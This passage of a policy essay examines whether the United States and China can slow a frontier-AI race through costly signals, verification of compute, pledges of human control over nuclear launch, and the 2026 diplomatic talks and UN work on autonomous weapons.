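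Bauschard's question about measurement raises the most serious problem for pacing, because a country can't safely give up six months of a lead unless it knows how long the lead is. If officials overestimate it, their country falls behind. They never slow down if they underestimate it, and the missile gap suggests that this is a real danger. It also suggests that correcting the estimate may not slow a programme that has already begun.

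Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to keep American hegemony in advanced technology. Japanese nationalists made a similar complaint about the 5:5:3 ratio. If America designs a slowdown to preserve its own lead, China would have to accept second place, which even a government with no interest in conquest might refuse.

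By November, Amodei wanted legislation to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Signals an aggressor could not afford

Each of these policies would be safer if states could prove that they were content with the status quo. Stated aims prove little, so a state would need a costly signal, which is a sacrifice that a peaceful state could accept but an expansionist one would find too great.

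Suppose any state gains 5 from being trusted, because its rival will then slow down. If a peaceful state would lose 2 by accepting a limit on its forces and an expansionist state would lose 8, only the peaceful state will accept. If the expansionist state would lose only 3, both will accept, and the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces. Even a large sacrifice is therefore no evidence of peaceful intentions if it would hurt an expansionist state no more than a peaceful one.

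Real signals are less clear-cut. Suppose again that a government gives its rival a 20 per cent chance of being expansionist, and that 60 per cent of peaceful states would accept a certain limit but only 10 per cent of expansionist ones would. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is expansionist falls to 4 per cent. If it refuses, the chance rises to 36 per cent, so it is still more likely to be peaceful.

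Four kinds of agreement on AI come up often.

| Measure | Could an expansionist state copy it cheaply? | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Usually, since it could reverse most limits with new software | Hardly at all for software; better for numbers and places |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Shared testing rules | Yes, unless it is in a hurry | Partly, if evaluators get inside |
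| Inspections of computing | Not if it is hiding a very large project | Fairly well for the largest data centres; poorly for weapons software |

An armed drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may need only a software change to fire without it. A state could keep such drones while a treaty is in force and convert them on the first day of a war. Limiting the number of drones a state owns would constrain an aggressor more, but it would also hurt a defender like Ukraine, which relies on large numbers of them.

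The United States promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of critical decisions about nuclear weapons, and Britain and France joined it in a promise about launches. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) explained that China saw little to gain from a joint pledge because Washington would only be offering what it had already promised. President Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless endorsed the principle of human control in November 2024.

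Almost any ruler, however aggressive, wants to decide personally whether to start a nuclear war, so the pledge is weak evidence of a state's territorial aims. It may even be misleading, because the state most likely to break it might be frightened rather than greedy. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system that could automate a launch, and suggest that automation would appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground. The pledge is still worth having, because both kinds of state would suffer from a launch that nobody ordered.

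Testing takes time, so a common testing rule would hinder a government that planned to attack next spring, but not one prepared to wait ten years. An aggressor also has a reason to test, since it wants weapons that work. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking whether companies keep their promises, and Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its competitors. Governments would probably not let a rival's evaluators into their weapons laboratories. They could more easily exchange testing methods and accident reports, though neither would show how they planned to use a system that passed.

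Agreeing to inspections of computing comes closest to a costly signal, because a state secretly building superintelligence would then have to give up the project or risk getting caught. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features on the chips could add more checks.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspections reveal either too little to build trust or so much that they endanger the inspected state. According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this problem is hardest to avoid when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it has spread throughout the economy. Both are true of military AI in general. A superintelligence project would stand out more, at least until someone built a superintelligence and put it to use.

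Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code inside a data centre and report only whether the operators were complying, so no foreign official would learn any secrets. That would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, provided both governments trusted the inspecting software. Inspection would also get harder over time if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which nobody could monitor from space.

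Refusing inspectors, like refusing a treaty, is weak evidence of expansionist aims, because a state such as China could reasonably fear that a stronger rival would use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. The most convincing signals between China and the United States may come from outside AI. For example, if China stopped converting ferries to carry landing vehicles, it would give up a capability it needs to invade Taiwan but not to defend itself.

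### Where the talks stand

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, contains proposals from two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to excuse different practices.

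Neither government had endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The newspaper also quotes Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who wrote in February that both countries showed signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems. A promise about launch decisions doesn't cover software that sorts the warnings a president would act on.

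Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit. After the visit, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. But if an AI system attacked a command network, the government operating it would call to say it was an accident whether or not that was true, so it would need to supply evidence, such as the system's logs.

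The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Without a written agreement, neither government can show that the other has broken its word, so the promise does very little to constrain either of them.

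On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed working for five years towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
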